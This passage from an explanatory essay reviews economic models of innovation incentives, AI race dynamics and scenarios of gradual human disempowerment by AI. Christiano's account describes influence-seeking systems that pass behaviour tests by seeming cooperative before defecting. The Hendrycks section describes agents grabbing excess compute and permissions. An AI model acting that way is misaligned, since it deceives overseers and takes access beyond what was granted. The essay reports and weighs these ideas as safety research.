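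Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse. They pointed out that Dvorak had been the Navy's expert on time-and-motion studies during the war, and gave more weight to a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration, in which ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice on Dvorak's layout to regain their old speed. QWERTY typists then received extra practice too, and improved faster than the typists who had switched.

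Later work has mostly supported their side. Kay (2013) found in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were efficient solutions to their own users' problems. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for groups that stayed with an inferior product and found none. But people in a laboratory can switch without retraining a workforce or replacing equipment, so the experiment may understate the difficulty of switching.

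The keyboard is thus a poor example of a market stuck with a bad product, but it does show persistence. Billions of people still use a layout from the 1870s, whether or not a slightly different start would have given them another that works about as well. This persistence matters more than typing speed to the claim that incentives steer technology, because everyone in Arthur's model responds to rewards, yet you can't predict from the rewards alone which technology they will end up with.

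### Machines that replace workers or assist them

Governments also change the rewards for invention, often without meaning to. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) calculated effective tax rates, which combine all the taxes and deductions on something into a single rate. The rate on US labour was about 25.5%, while the rate on equipment and software, which firms use to automate work, was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after a 2017 tax reform. About half of the fall up to the 2010s came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let firms deduct the cost of a machine from their taxable income sooner.

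Such a gap can lead a firm to use a machine instead of a worker. In an invented example, a $1,000 machine loses $139 of its value each year, and its investors want to keep $40 a year after tax. If their return is taxed at 20%, the machine has to earn them $50, so it costs $189 a year to use. If the tax is 5%, it has to earn them $42, so it costs $181. A worker can do the same job for $185, of which $47 goes to tax and $138 to the worker. The firm therefore uses the worker when the tax on capital is 20% and the machine when it is 5%.

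The firm saves $4 a year by switching to the machine. But the machine uses $179 of resources (the $139 and the $40) to do a job that the worker would have done for $138, so the country is $41 worse off. The government bears the loss, because it gives up $47 in tax on the worker and collects only $2 on the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this kind of automation "so-so", because it displaces workers without raising productivity much. The calculation assumes that the worker's time is worth no more than $138 elsewhere. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that when a machine takes over one task, such as running a supermarket checkout, the workers it frees can do other productive things.

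In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, and moving to them from the rates of the 2010s would raise employment by 4%. The tax cuts on capital between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by only 1%, at a cost to the government of about $163,000 per job. An equally expensive cut in labour taxes would have created jobs for about $46,000 each.

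The tax rate on equipment fell by three-quarters between 2000 and 2018, but this had little effect on automation. By their estimate, machines did 27.1% of tasks under the 2000 tax system and 27.8% under the 2018 system. Their model supports the view that the tax code leads firms to automate more, but the effect is weak compared with what falling computer prices or better software could do.

Zwick (2020), in *Comments on "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*, thought that even this might be too much. Faster depreciation changes when a firm takes its deductions but not their total. With a 21% tax rate, a firm that buys a $1,000 machine saves $210 in tax whether it deducts the whole cost at once or in five yearly instalments. At an interest rate of 3%, getting the money at once is worth only about $12 more. Zwick also disputed their assumption about how strongly the supply of capital responds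 to taxes, citing a study that found a response about ten times as large or more. If he is right, the best tax on capital would be lower than they calculated, and the existing rates would be less biased.

Zwick also described direct evidence on jobs from studies of firms and regions that benefited more from faster depreciation. Their investment rose, and their employment stayed the same or rose too. One study found that firms which bought more equipment in response hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. This fits the idea that the machines replaced some workers and assisted others. Zwick concluded that different but defensible assumptions would change the numbers, but that the qualitative argument was better supported.

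Congress has since widened the gap again. The immediate deduction for the full cost of equipment had shrunk to 40% by 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), and a law of July 2025 restored it to 100%, this time permanently. Firms can also once again deduct domestic research costs immediately instead of over five years, according to MUFG's *The OBBBA Made Permanent Changes to the US Tax Code* (2025). This makes research cheaper whether it is meant to replace workers or assist them, but the equipment deduction favors machines over workers because it lowers only the cost of machines.

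The tax gap affects which machines inventors develop, as well as which existing ones firms buy, because inventors earn money from what firms will buy. For example, a software company may be able to afford to develop only one of two products. The first does a job that now costs an employer $185 in labour, including $47 of tax. The second makes possible a new service that customers will pay $200 for, but the employer has to hire a worker at the same $185 to provide it. The employer will pay up to $185 for the first product and only $15 for the second. Without the tax on labour, the worker would cost $138, so the employer would pay up to $138 for the first and $62 for the second. The tax therefore makes the product that replaces a worker worth $47 more to its developer, and the product that creates a job worth $47 less.

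Acemoglu and colleagues give a more general version of this argument, in which work on automation takes resources away from technologies that create new tasks for people. They conclude that a government may need to redirect research even if it has set its taxes on labour and capital perfectly. This part of their paper is theory, and they do not estimate how many inventions the tax gap has diverted. The studies of energy and drugs make some diversion likely, but their estimates of how strongly inventors respond vary too widely to show whether it is large.

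## The first models of an AI race, 2013 to 2020

Taxes and market size affect which inventions are profitable. If only the first inventor gets paid, each inventor also has to worry about how fast the others are working. Economists had models of this problem by the late 1970s, and AI researchers later studied a more dangerous version of it.

*Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) described identical firms competing for a single prize, such as a patent. Each firm decides once how much to spend on research. Spending more makes an early discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the first firm to succeed gets the whole prize.

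Suppose the prize is worth $800 million and the interest rate is 10%. A firm that spends $100 million will make the discovery in ten years on average, and halving that time costs four times as much. A firm without rivals does best to spend $100 million. If two firms compete, each spends about $88 million, and if five compete, each spends about $53 million, because each is less likely to win. But total spending rises to $176 million with two firms and $264 million with five, and the average wait for the first discovery falls to 5.3 and 2.8 years.

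If the five firms could agree on the budget that maximised their joint profit, each would spend less than $18 million and the wait would be 4.8 years. They spend three times as much because no firm counts the harm its spending does to the others' chances. Loury found a second kind of waste, in which new firms keep entering as long as there is any profit left to compete for. According to *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, some duplication is worthwhile when nobody knows which attempt will succeed, but competition may still produce too much of it.

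Haste in Loury's race wastes money, but it doesn't make the invention any worse.

### Paying for speed with safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

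Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point in a contest where abilities often differ by several points. If μ is 0.5, dropping every precaution can make up for any difference in ability.

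Suppose two teams have μ and e both at 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation of AI developers in 2013, who knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. If both teams choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The cut leaves the team about 0.005 better off, so both teams have reason to make it, and do.

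As safety falls, winning is worth less because the winner's AI is less likely to work. When both teams have cut safety to 0.5, another percentage point in the chance of winning is worth only 0.005. A team would lose the same amount from the added risk, so neither gains by cutting safety further. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed safe.

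The same reasoning gives the equilibrium for n teams. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing. The extra risk costs the team ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to 1 or more, the teams choose total safety.

The teams in this model suffer the full loss from a disaster, yet they still accept a 50% chance of one. They have a collective action problem even without an externality, and any harm to the public would add to the loss.

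### Rivals, hostility and information

With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which now happens one time in five, while the advantage from cutting corners is as large as before. But if μ is 5 or more, even five hostile teams choose total safety, because cutting corners gains them too little.

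Less hostility always makes the race safer or leaves it as safe as it was. If e falls from 1 to 0.5, teams in a two-team race become completely safe, and teams in a five-team race raise their safety from 0.2 to 0.4. A company also has an e of 0.5 if it would keep half the value of winning after a rival wins, perhaps by selling a similar product later, whether or not it likes the rival.

The effect of information is less obvious. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team knows it will rarely win, so it loses little by being reckless. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it can be only as careful as its lead allows. Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. The leader can choose a safety level as high as 0.6. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, and winning that way would be worth just under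 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the second team doesn't try. If the leader chose 0.7, the second team would do better to overtake it.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
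| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Once teams know their own capability, learning their rivals' capabilities too lowers the danger when μ is 1 and raises it when μ is 5. When μ is 1, a team that can't see its rivals' capabilities always takes some risk, while one that can see it is half a point ahead takes none. When μ is 5, a team that can't see its rivals' capabilities takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. This is less likely with more teams, so adding teams makes the race slightly safer in this one case. Once capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the second-place team is close behind, which is more common with five teams.

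Economists had already found that close races are the most intense. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) models a patent race with several stages, in which firms try hardest when they are level and have few stages left.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams, building trust between them, and steering research toward methods for which recklessness brings little advantage. They also saw that secrecy about capabilities, which their results often favour, could make trust harder to build. Their percentages are not forecasts, because they had no measurements of μ or e for real developers. (Calibrated models and a laboratory experiment followed in 2026.)

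### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues went back to the simpler game in which two labs choose between careful and fast development, and asked what would make being careful the better choice. They identified five factors, which are trust and the game's four payoffs.

| Factor | What changes for a lab | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Its rival is more likely to be careful | Labs explain their release decisions and admit outside visitors |
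| Shared upside | It gains more when both are careful | Customers pay more for safe systems |
| Low exposure | It loses less if it alone is careful | Labs agree beforehand to share the winner's profits |
| Low advantage | It gains less if it alone is fast | Courts make careless labs pay damages |
| Shared downside | It gets less when both are fast | Labs learn that a risk they had ignored is real |

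In the earlier stag hunt, moving any one of the four payoffs by half a point in the right direction lowers the trust a lab needs in order to be careful from two-thirds to one half. Two labs that give each other a 60% chance of being careful would then both be careful. Half a point isn't enough to make labs careful in the prisoner's dilemma, where speed is a full point better.

The finding that ignorance is safest and Askell and colleagues' recommendation of openness are about different kinds of information. The finding is about labs knowing how capable their rivals are, and therefore how close the race is. Askell and colleagues want labs to know how careful their rivals are, so that each lab can tell whether its own care will be returned. An inspector could in principle reveal a lab's carefulness without its capability by publishing only its safety practices, but in practice a detailed safety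 report on a new model will reveal a good deal about what the model can do.

Customers, courts and regulators can all improve these payoffs from outside. Customers reward safety if they can recognise it, but Askell and colleagues expect buyers of AI to find this hard, just as air passengers can't check aviation software. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method if the first failure may be irreversible. Liability works if somebody can trace the harm to a company. A court can trace an injury to a faulty brake, but it can hardly trace a general loss of trust in what people read online to a particular company.

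Regulators can ban carelessness or fine companies for it. But if they can't measure how dangerous a system is, they may be too strict or too lenient. Companies can also move to another country. Even so, companies sometimes ask for regulation. Microsoft did so in 2018 for facial recognition, where a company may never recover what it spends on safeguards against misuse.

An industry can also regulate itself, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants, with Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, monitors it and can impose real penalties.

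### When regulating a race helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked whether a race needs regulation at all. In their model, which they revised in January 2020, two teams work in rounds toward a large final prize and earn smaller benefits on the way. A safe team pays a cost in every round. An unsafe team avoids the cost and works faster, but risks a setback that wipes out all its gains. A team can also start safe and then copy its rival's last move. Teams tend to imitate those that have earned more, like the managers in Alchian's account, rather than calculate the best strategy.

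Suppose the final prize is close and so large that the other costs and benefits hardly matter. It is worth 100 to a safe team, which works at normal speed. Unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast, and because earnings in the model are per round, the prize is worth 150 to them if they avoid a setback. If the risk of a setback is 60%, two safe teams get 50 each and two unsafe teams get 30 each. When an unsafe team meets a safe one, the unsafe team gets 60 and the safe team gets nothing. The teams therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up unsafe.

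When the risk is below 33%, two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones. Han and colleagues call this range the innovation zone. Between 33% and 78% is the dilemma zone, where both teams would earn more if both were safe, but imitation makes them unsafe. Above 78% is the compliance zone, where unsafe teams fail so often that imitation leads teams to safety without any help. If s is now the speed of an unsafe team, the boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), so both rise when cutting corners saves more time.

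A rule that forces teams to be safe therefore helps them in the dilemma zone. It has no effect in the compliance zone, and it deprives them of the gains from speed in the innovation zone. With more teams, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include one unsafe team, which then wins.

When the prize is far away, the smaller benefits of each round matter more and teams are usually safe. Han and colleagues found that at fairly low levels of risk, teams can be more cautious than is good for them, so a regulator would help them by monitoring less. Monitoring has a strong effect in a long race, because a team caught being unsafe loses its income for the round. It has little effect when the prize is close, because one round's income is tiny compared with the prize. Any fine that stays small as the prize grows, such as the $1 million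 maximum in SB 53, has the same weakness.

The conclusion that regulation can do harm depends on measuring welfare by the racers' average payoff. At a 30% risk of a setback, two unsafe teams get 52.5 each instead of 50, a combined gain of 5. If the unsafe race did more than 5 of expected damage to anyone else, safety would be better overall. Han and colleagues also tried versions in which the racers share the damage from a setback, and found the same boundaries for a close prize. But a regulator has to consider people who aren't in the race, and for a technology that could harm millions of them, a 33% risk of disaster is far too high a limit for the innovation zone.

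### Assumptions the models share

In all three AI models, being first brings a large reward. In real races, losers often get something too. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2012) gives the loser of a patent race a positive payoff, because patents protect inventions imperfectly and the loser can imitate the winner. Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) cites several studies which found that patents offer little protection in many industries. He concludes that competition generally encourages innovation when the winner can exclude others and discourages it when the winner can't, with important exceptions.

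Askell and colleagues add that AI development may have no finish line, in which case labs compete to stay ahead indefinitely. Anthropic's rise past OpenAI in revenue suggests that an early lead in AI isn't decisive. Someone who expects a much larger prize later could reply that the race for that prize isn't over.

The AI models also hold the number of teams fixed during the race, whereas Loury let new firms enter. So the AI models can't show whether restraint by the existing labs would attract a new competitor, or whether a reckless lab would lose its investors and drop out.

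The most important assumption in these models is that safety slows development. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that AI needs at least some kinds of safety to be effective in the real world. Askell and colleagues assume only that money spent on safety adds less to speed than the same money spent elsewhere. Safety can also increase sales, and the income can fund faster research. The scientist Michael Nielsen calls safety work that companies fund for this reason "market-supplied safety".

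Suppose customers prefer a careful team's product, so the team recovers half of the points it loses by being careful. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ and e at 1 and nobody's capability known, two teams would then choose total safety instead of running a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams would run a 60% risk instead of 80%. Customer preference can therefore reduce the risk even when it offsets only part of what a team loses by being careful.

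This applies only to precautions that customers notice. A business will stop paying for an agent that deletes its files, so a lab has good reason to fix that fault. But customers can't see how likely a lab is to cause a catastrophe, so a lab that reduces this risk gets no extra sales, and the original assumption still holds.

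## Accounts of AI harm without a culprit, 2014 to 2026

In the race models, a disaster starts when one team's careless AI fails. Other writers have asked whether AI could end badly even if nobody intends harm and no single accident causes it. Their accounts are mostly arguments and invented stories. There is evidence from economics and history for some of the premises, but none yet for the endings, which all lie in the future.

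### Competition that uses up what people value

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) gave the idea its best-known name. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took the name from a demon in an Allen Ginsberg poem and used it for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. He imagined a country with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Nobody benefits from the shocks, but they continue because anyone who stopped alone would be killed.

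Most of Alexander's other examples are about competitors who gain an advantage by giving up something they value. In one, rats live comfortably on an island and make art until their numbers outgrow the food. One group gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and it raises more young. After enough generations no rat makes art, and food is as scarce as ever. The pattern resembles Alchian's selection among firms, and Alexander also saw it in sweatshops, arms races and the spread of farming.

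The country is in a kind of stag hunt, so a believable public announcement might be enough to end the shocks. But the rats need a rule and someone to enforce it, because if they all went back to art, the first group to give it up would again raise more young.

Alexander named four things that have kept competition from destroying everything else: spare resources, physical limits, coordination through governments and customs, and the need to satisfy customers, workers and voters. For example, a coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't let quality fall so far that Americans stop buying its coffee, or wages fall so far that Ethiopians stop working there. But if someone invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply, the plantation no longer has to offer the pickers anything. Most later accounts of AI harm without a culprit build on this point.

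Zvi replied in 2019 that such reasoning treats competition as effectively perfect, at least over time, even though many institutions are doing fairly well. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume 100% selfish behaviour, and that 95% would be enough to change his conclusion. Whether 95% is enough depends on how much there is to gain by acting selfishly. Suppose a lab in the earlier prisoner's dilemma gives its own payoff 95% of the weight and its rival's payoff 5%. Against a careful rival, it values care at 3 and speed at 3.85, so it still goes fast. Care becomes the better choice only if the lab gives its rival's payoff more than a third of the weight.

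### Getting what is easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described AI failure as a slow process, and thought it would probably not look like a powerful, malicious machine taking everyone by surprise. The process starts from the difference between goals people can measure and goals they can't. A campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but trial and error is no use for helping him work out whether he should vote for her, because no quick measurement shows which message helped.

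Policing gives another example. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 600 of them. An extra patrol would prevent 50 crimes and cut reports to 570. A longer complaint form would prevent no crimes but would discourage 100 victims from reporting, cutting reports to 500. A police force that judges methods by reported crime will choose the longer form.

Machine learning makes this worse because it can search through far more methods. If one method in 200 reduces reported crime without reducing actual crime, a police force that tries five methods at random has about a 2.5% chance of finding one, while a program that tries a thousand has a 99% chance.

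For a while, people can notice when a measure is being gamed and choose a better one, such as a survey of victims. Christiano expected this to become too complex for people to do unaided, so they would hand it to AI systems that also learn by trial and error to satisfy some measure. In this scenario, which he called "going out with a whimper", companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would own more and more on paper, while their advisers persuaded them that they were having an effect on the world. Because people really would be getting richer for a time, well-informed observers could sincerely disagree about whether anything was wrong.

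Institutions often pursue a measure at the expense of its purpose. Christiano predicts that AI will greatly widen the gap between the two, which depends on AI improving the search for ways to game measures faster than it improves measurement. An AI system that could talk at length with every resident of a city, for example, would make unreported crime much easier to count.

Christiano also described a failure that ends "with a bang", although by then the machines have aims of their own. Training keeps the systems that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because good scores bring it more influence. Tests for good behaviour don't easily remove such systems, because a system can pass by seeming well-behaved. These systems might be useful for years and then stop cooperating during a war or a cyberattack, when people could no longer recover from many automated systems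 failing together. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

### Processes that survive the loss of any participant

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, wanted to move attention away from the aims of particular machines. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) introduced the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a chain of events that tends to reach the same end whoever carries out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. It may be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one member out of it.

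Critch thought that a robust process probably has a control loop, which corrects departures from its course as a thermostat corrects temperature. In a market, the control loop is the loss of customers. Suppose an industry has ten firms of equal size. Nine automate their management, and the tenth refuses and loses a fifth of its market share each year as a result. After five years its share has fallen from 10% to 3.3%, leaving automated firms with 96.7% of the market, and the outcome would be much the same whichever firm had refused.

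Critch's main story begins with software that advises managers on profitable decisions. It soon directs their staff too, so companies replace managers and sometimes chief executives. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Together, those in materials, construction, property and utilities, along with robotic factories, can make almost anything without outside help. Critch called this group the production web. One member then develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software, and within a few years machines have replaced nearly all the web's workers.

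At first people benefit from plentiful, cheap goods, and the workers retire on generous terms. Because antitrust law judges companies largely by their effect on consumers, nobody can make a legal case against the web. Its companies switch to digital currencies that regulators struggle to follow, and even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web's facilities, which are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer need people as workers, suppliers or customers, and they eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

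In another version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, the banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or decline. All the versions end the same way, but Critch wrote them all, so they illustrate how the outcome could survive such changes without showing that it would in real markets. A reviewer on LessWrong, who has everyone they mentor study the post, objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel against automation. In the ten-firm example, if customers liked dealing with people, the firm that refused might gain market share.

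Critch suggested reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and giving AI systems better aims. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, emphasized market structure, including monopolies, regulation and unions, and thought AI companies might require new grounds for antitrust enforcement. Critch also pointed out that some robust processes are useful. He endorsed a proposal for private regulators to compete at finding ways to control AI, which would direct competitive pressure toward safety.

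### Would a company ruin its own owners?

Christiano objected that Critch had skipped a step. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could also be fully automated, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as they do. He asked when such a company would start using its resources against its shareholders, who do not want to die or lose control. If a company pursued production for its own sake, he argued, its AI would have the wrong aims, which is the ordinary problem of making one system do what its owner wants. If each AI served its owners well and the owners were all still ruined, the AIs would have failed badly at bargaining with one another.

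Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment, the fit between what an AI does and what people want, as something a system either has or lacks, while he himself treated it as a matter of degree. Each company might satisfy the people who deal with it well enough to stay in business, while the web of companies as a whole went against what people want. Critch also imagined two societies with advanced AI, one of which contains a group that cares more about efficiency than about human values. Automation gives that society an advantage over the other, and by the time the leaders notice, they have little power to suppress the group.

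Companies that faithfully serve their owners could still ruin them, as Hardin's herdsmen ruin their pasture. Suppose 100 companies each belong to a different hundredth of the population, and each can profit by damaging a water supply that everyone shares. A company's owners keep all of its profit and bear only 1% of the damage it does, so the company serves them by going ahead. But once all 100 companies do the same, the owners may lose more than they gain.

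This answers Christiano only if the owners can't agree on a limit. A hundred groups with capable AI advisers should find it easier to agree than herdsmen did. But Critch's companies have objectives that nobody can inspect, and their owners might not learn of the damage in time. So Christiano and Critch disagree mainly about whether people will have AI advisers they can trust. The production web looks like an avoidable mistake if people have such advisers. Without them, the problem starts with individual AI systems, as Christiano said, and competition makes it worse.

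### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution generally favours selfish species, probably including future AIs, and that this may lead to human extinction. Natural selection can act on machines that have no desire to survive, as long as they differ, their copies resemble them, and some leave more copies than others because of their differences. AI systems can meet these conditions because companies build models that behave differently, can copy a model exactly or train a new one on its output, and copy useful models more often.

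Suppose 1% of the AI agents in use are pushy, meaning they take more computing power and permissions than they need. This makes them more productive, so companies copy them 20% more often than other agents in each round of purchases. After 25 rounds about half of all agents are pushy, and after 50 rounds about 99% are.

But people decide which systems to copy. Christiano has argued that animal breeding is a better analogy than natural selection. He thought that carefully breeding humans for friendliness would plausibly keep working until they were far more capable than anyone alive today. By the same arithmetic, pushy agents become rarer if buyers reject more than one in six of them in each round and none of the others.

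A weak test would be enough to weed out pushy agents if buyers used it every time and it kept working. But the test might stop working, because the pushy agents that pass are the ones it can't detect, and companies copy those. Companies also have no reason to reject a pushy agent if it earns them more and others bear the harm. Which AI systems get chosen depends on how the people choosing them are rewarded, and those rewards could just as easily favour obedient systems.

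### Why institutions serve people

In 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extended these ideas to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*, published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They argued that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they fail if people do too badly. The researchers thought this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI does the work instead, both weaken, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

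In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and for over a century workers have received about 60% of what the economy produces. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to others. An AI that could do every mental task better and more cheaply would leave them no other tasks to move to.

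Companies would have several reasons to replace people with AI. Waiting for human approval slows decisions, and a company can copy software much faster than it can train a person. Employing people also means paying taxes and following safety rules that mostly don't apply to AI. And if students think AI will soon do a job, fewer of them train for it, so employers need AI more to fill the vacancies.

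People might still get richer. Suppose consumer spending doubles while the economy grows tenfold, mostly to build and run AI systems. Consumers' share of the economy would fall from 70% to 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

The paper's argument about culture is that ideas have always needed people to spread them. An idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful ideas could become. If AI systems write, recommend and read most text, an idea could spread without doing people any good. The paper's example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became training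 data, and later models from other companies could easily slip into the same behaviour. This is the closest the paper comes to direct evidence, but people did much of the spreading, and Sydney did little harm.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government adopts a policy that halves its citizens' earnings and therefore their taxes. If citizens provide 80% of its revenue, the government loses 40% of that revenue. If AI companies provide most of the revenue and citizens only 5%, the government loses 2.5%. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to attack a crowd. Automated forces might not refuse, and automated surveillance could stop a protest before it began.

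Governments that live on oil money tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and some historians trace mass education and voting rights partly to states' need for skilled workers and willing soldiers. Oil states are an imperfect test of what happens when governments don't need their people, since even their rulers need human guards and officials. Norway was a democracy before it found a great deal of oil and has remained one, though its citizens still work and pay taxes. An established democracy might therefore survive losing one kind of dependence on its citizens, though no country has yet lost every kind.

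### How one loss could cause another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state might not protect people if the economy stopped needing them, because influence between institutions can run in either direction. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape policy and public attitudes. A remedy can also shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect them, it gains power over what they read.

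How far the losses go depends on how strong these effects are. Suppose that when people lose one unit of influence over the economy, they lose half a unit over the state, and that each unit lost over the state takes away another half a unit over the economy. The first loss then leads to a further economic loss of a quarter of a unit, then a sixteenth, and the total loss of economic influence levels off at 1.33 units. If both effects were 1.1 instead of 0.5, each further loss would be larger than the last. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that the effects exist, but they don't estimate how large they are, so their argument leaves open whether a partial loss would become a complete one.

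Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They also suggest requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because every limit sacrifices some profit, which creates a reason to evade it, and because countries without limits may grow richer. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this loss of control as an unintentional risk with many agents. It concludes that much of the work of managing the risk would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met.

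### Objections and preconditions

Pensioners are a problem for the view that institutions serve people mainly because they need their labour. Most no longer work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, and the obvious explanation is that they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that today's workers expect to grow old themselves, and that elections are secure only while the state needs the whole population's cooperation. They may be right, but this answer rests on the same untested claim about why institutions serve people.

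Ownership might also protect people who no longer have jobs. Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterargument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite their strong starting position. But landowners mostly stayed rich, so they are a better example of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment.

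*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The assumption matters because partial and full automation can have opposite effects. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, since people become more productive at the rest, and collapse shortly before machines can do everything. If progress stopped partway, people might end up richer and still be needed. Rising wages today would therefore not refute the gradual scenarios.

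Subramanyam Sahoo's 2026 paper, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance, Circa 2049*, concerns people's ability to notice and resist disempowerment. It describes how people delegate decisions to AI because they are less efficient than AI at making them, lose the skill through lack of practice, and then find it harder to take the decisions back. In this account, the loss of skill leads to further delegation, whereas Kulveit and colleagues had concentrated on incentives.

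The decline may also have begun before AI. A national assessment found that the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, too early for AI to explain much of the rise. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that most citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. If that is right, the American government was often unresponsive to most citizens even while it depended fully on their work, and human labour is a weaker safeguard than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. People would then have less to lose when that safeguard goes, but they would also have less power to pass laws that might replace it.

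## Commercial pressure on the labs, 2015 to 2025

OpenAI's founders worried about commercial pressure on AI before the technology earned much money, and they designed their organisation to resist it. That makes its history a better test of the pressure than the history of a company that only ever promised to make a profit. There is also an unusual amount of evidence, because Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued OpenAI for abandoning its purpose, and the trial in 2026 made private notes, emails and sworn testimony public. According to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026), he lost because he had sued too late. The court therefore never decided whether he was right. Many of the witnesses also had a great deal of money or reputation at stake.

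### From donors to investors

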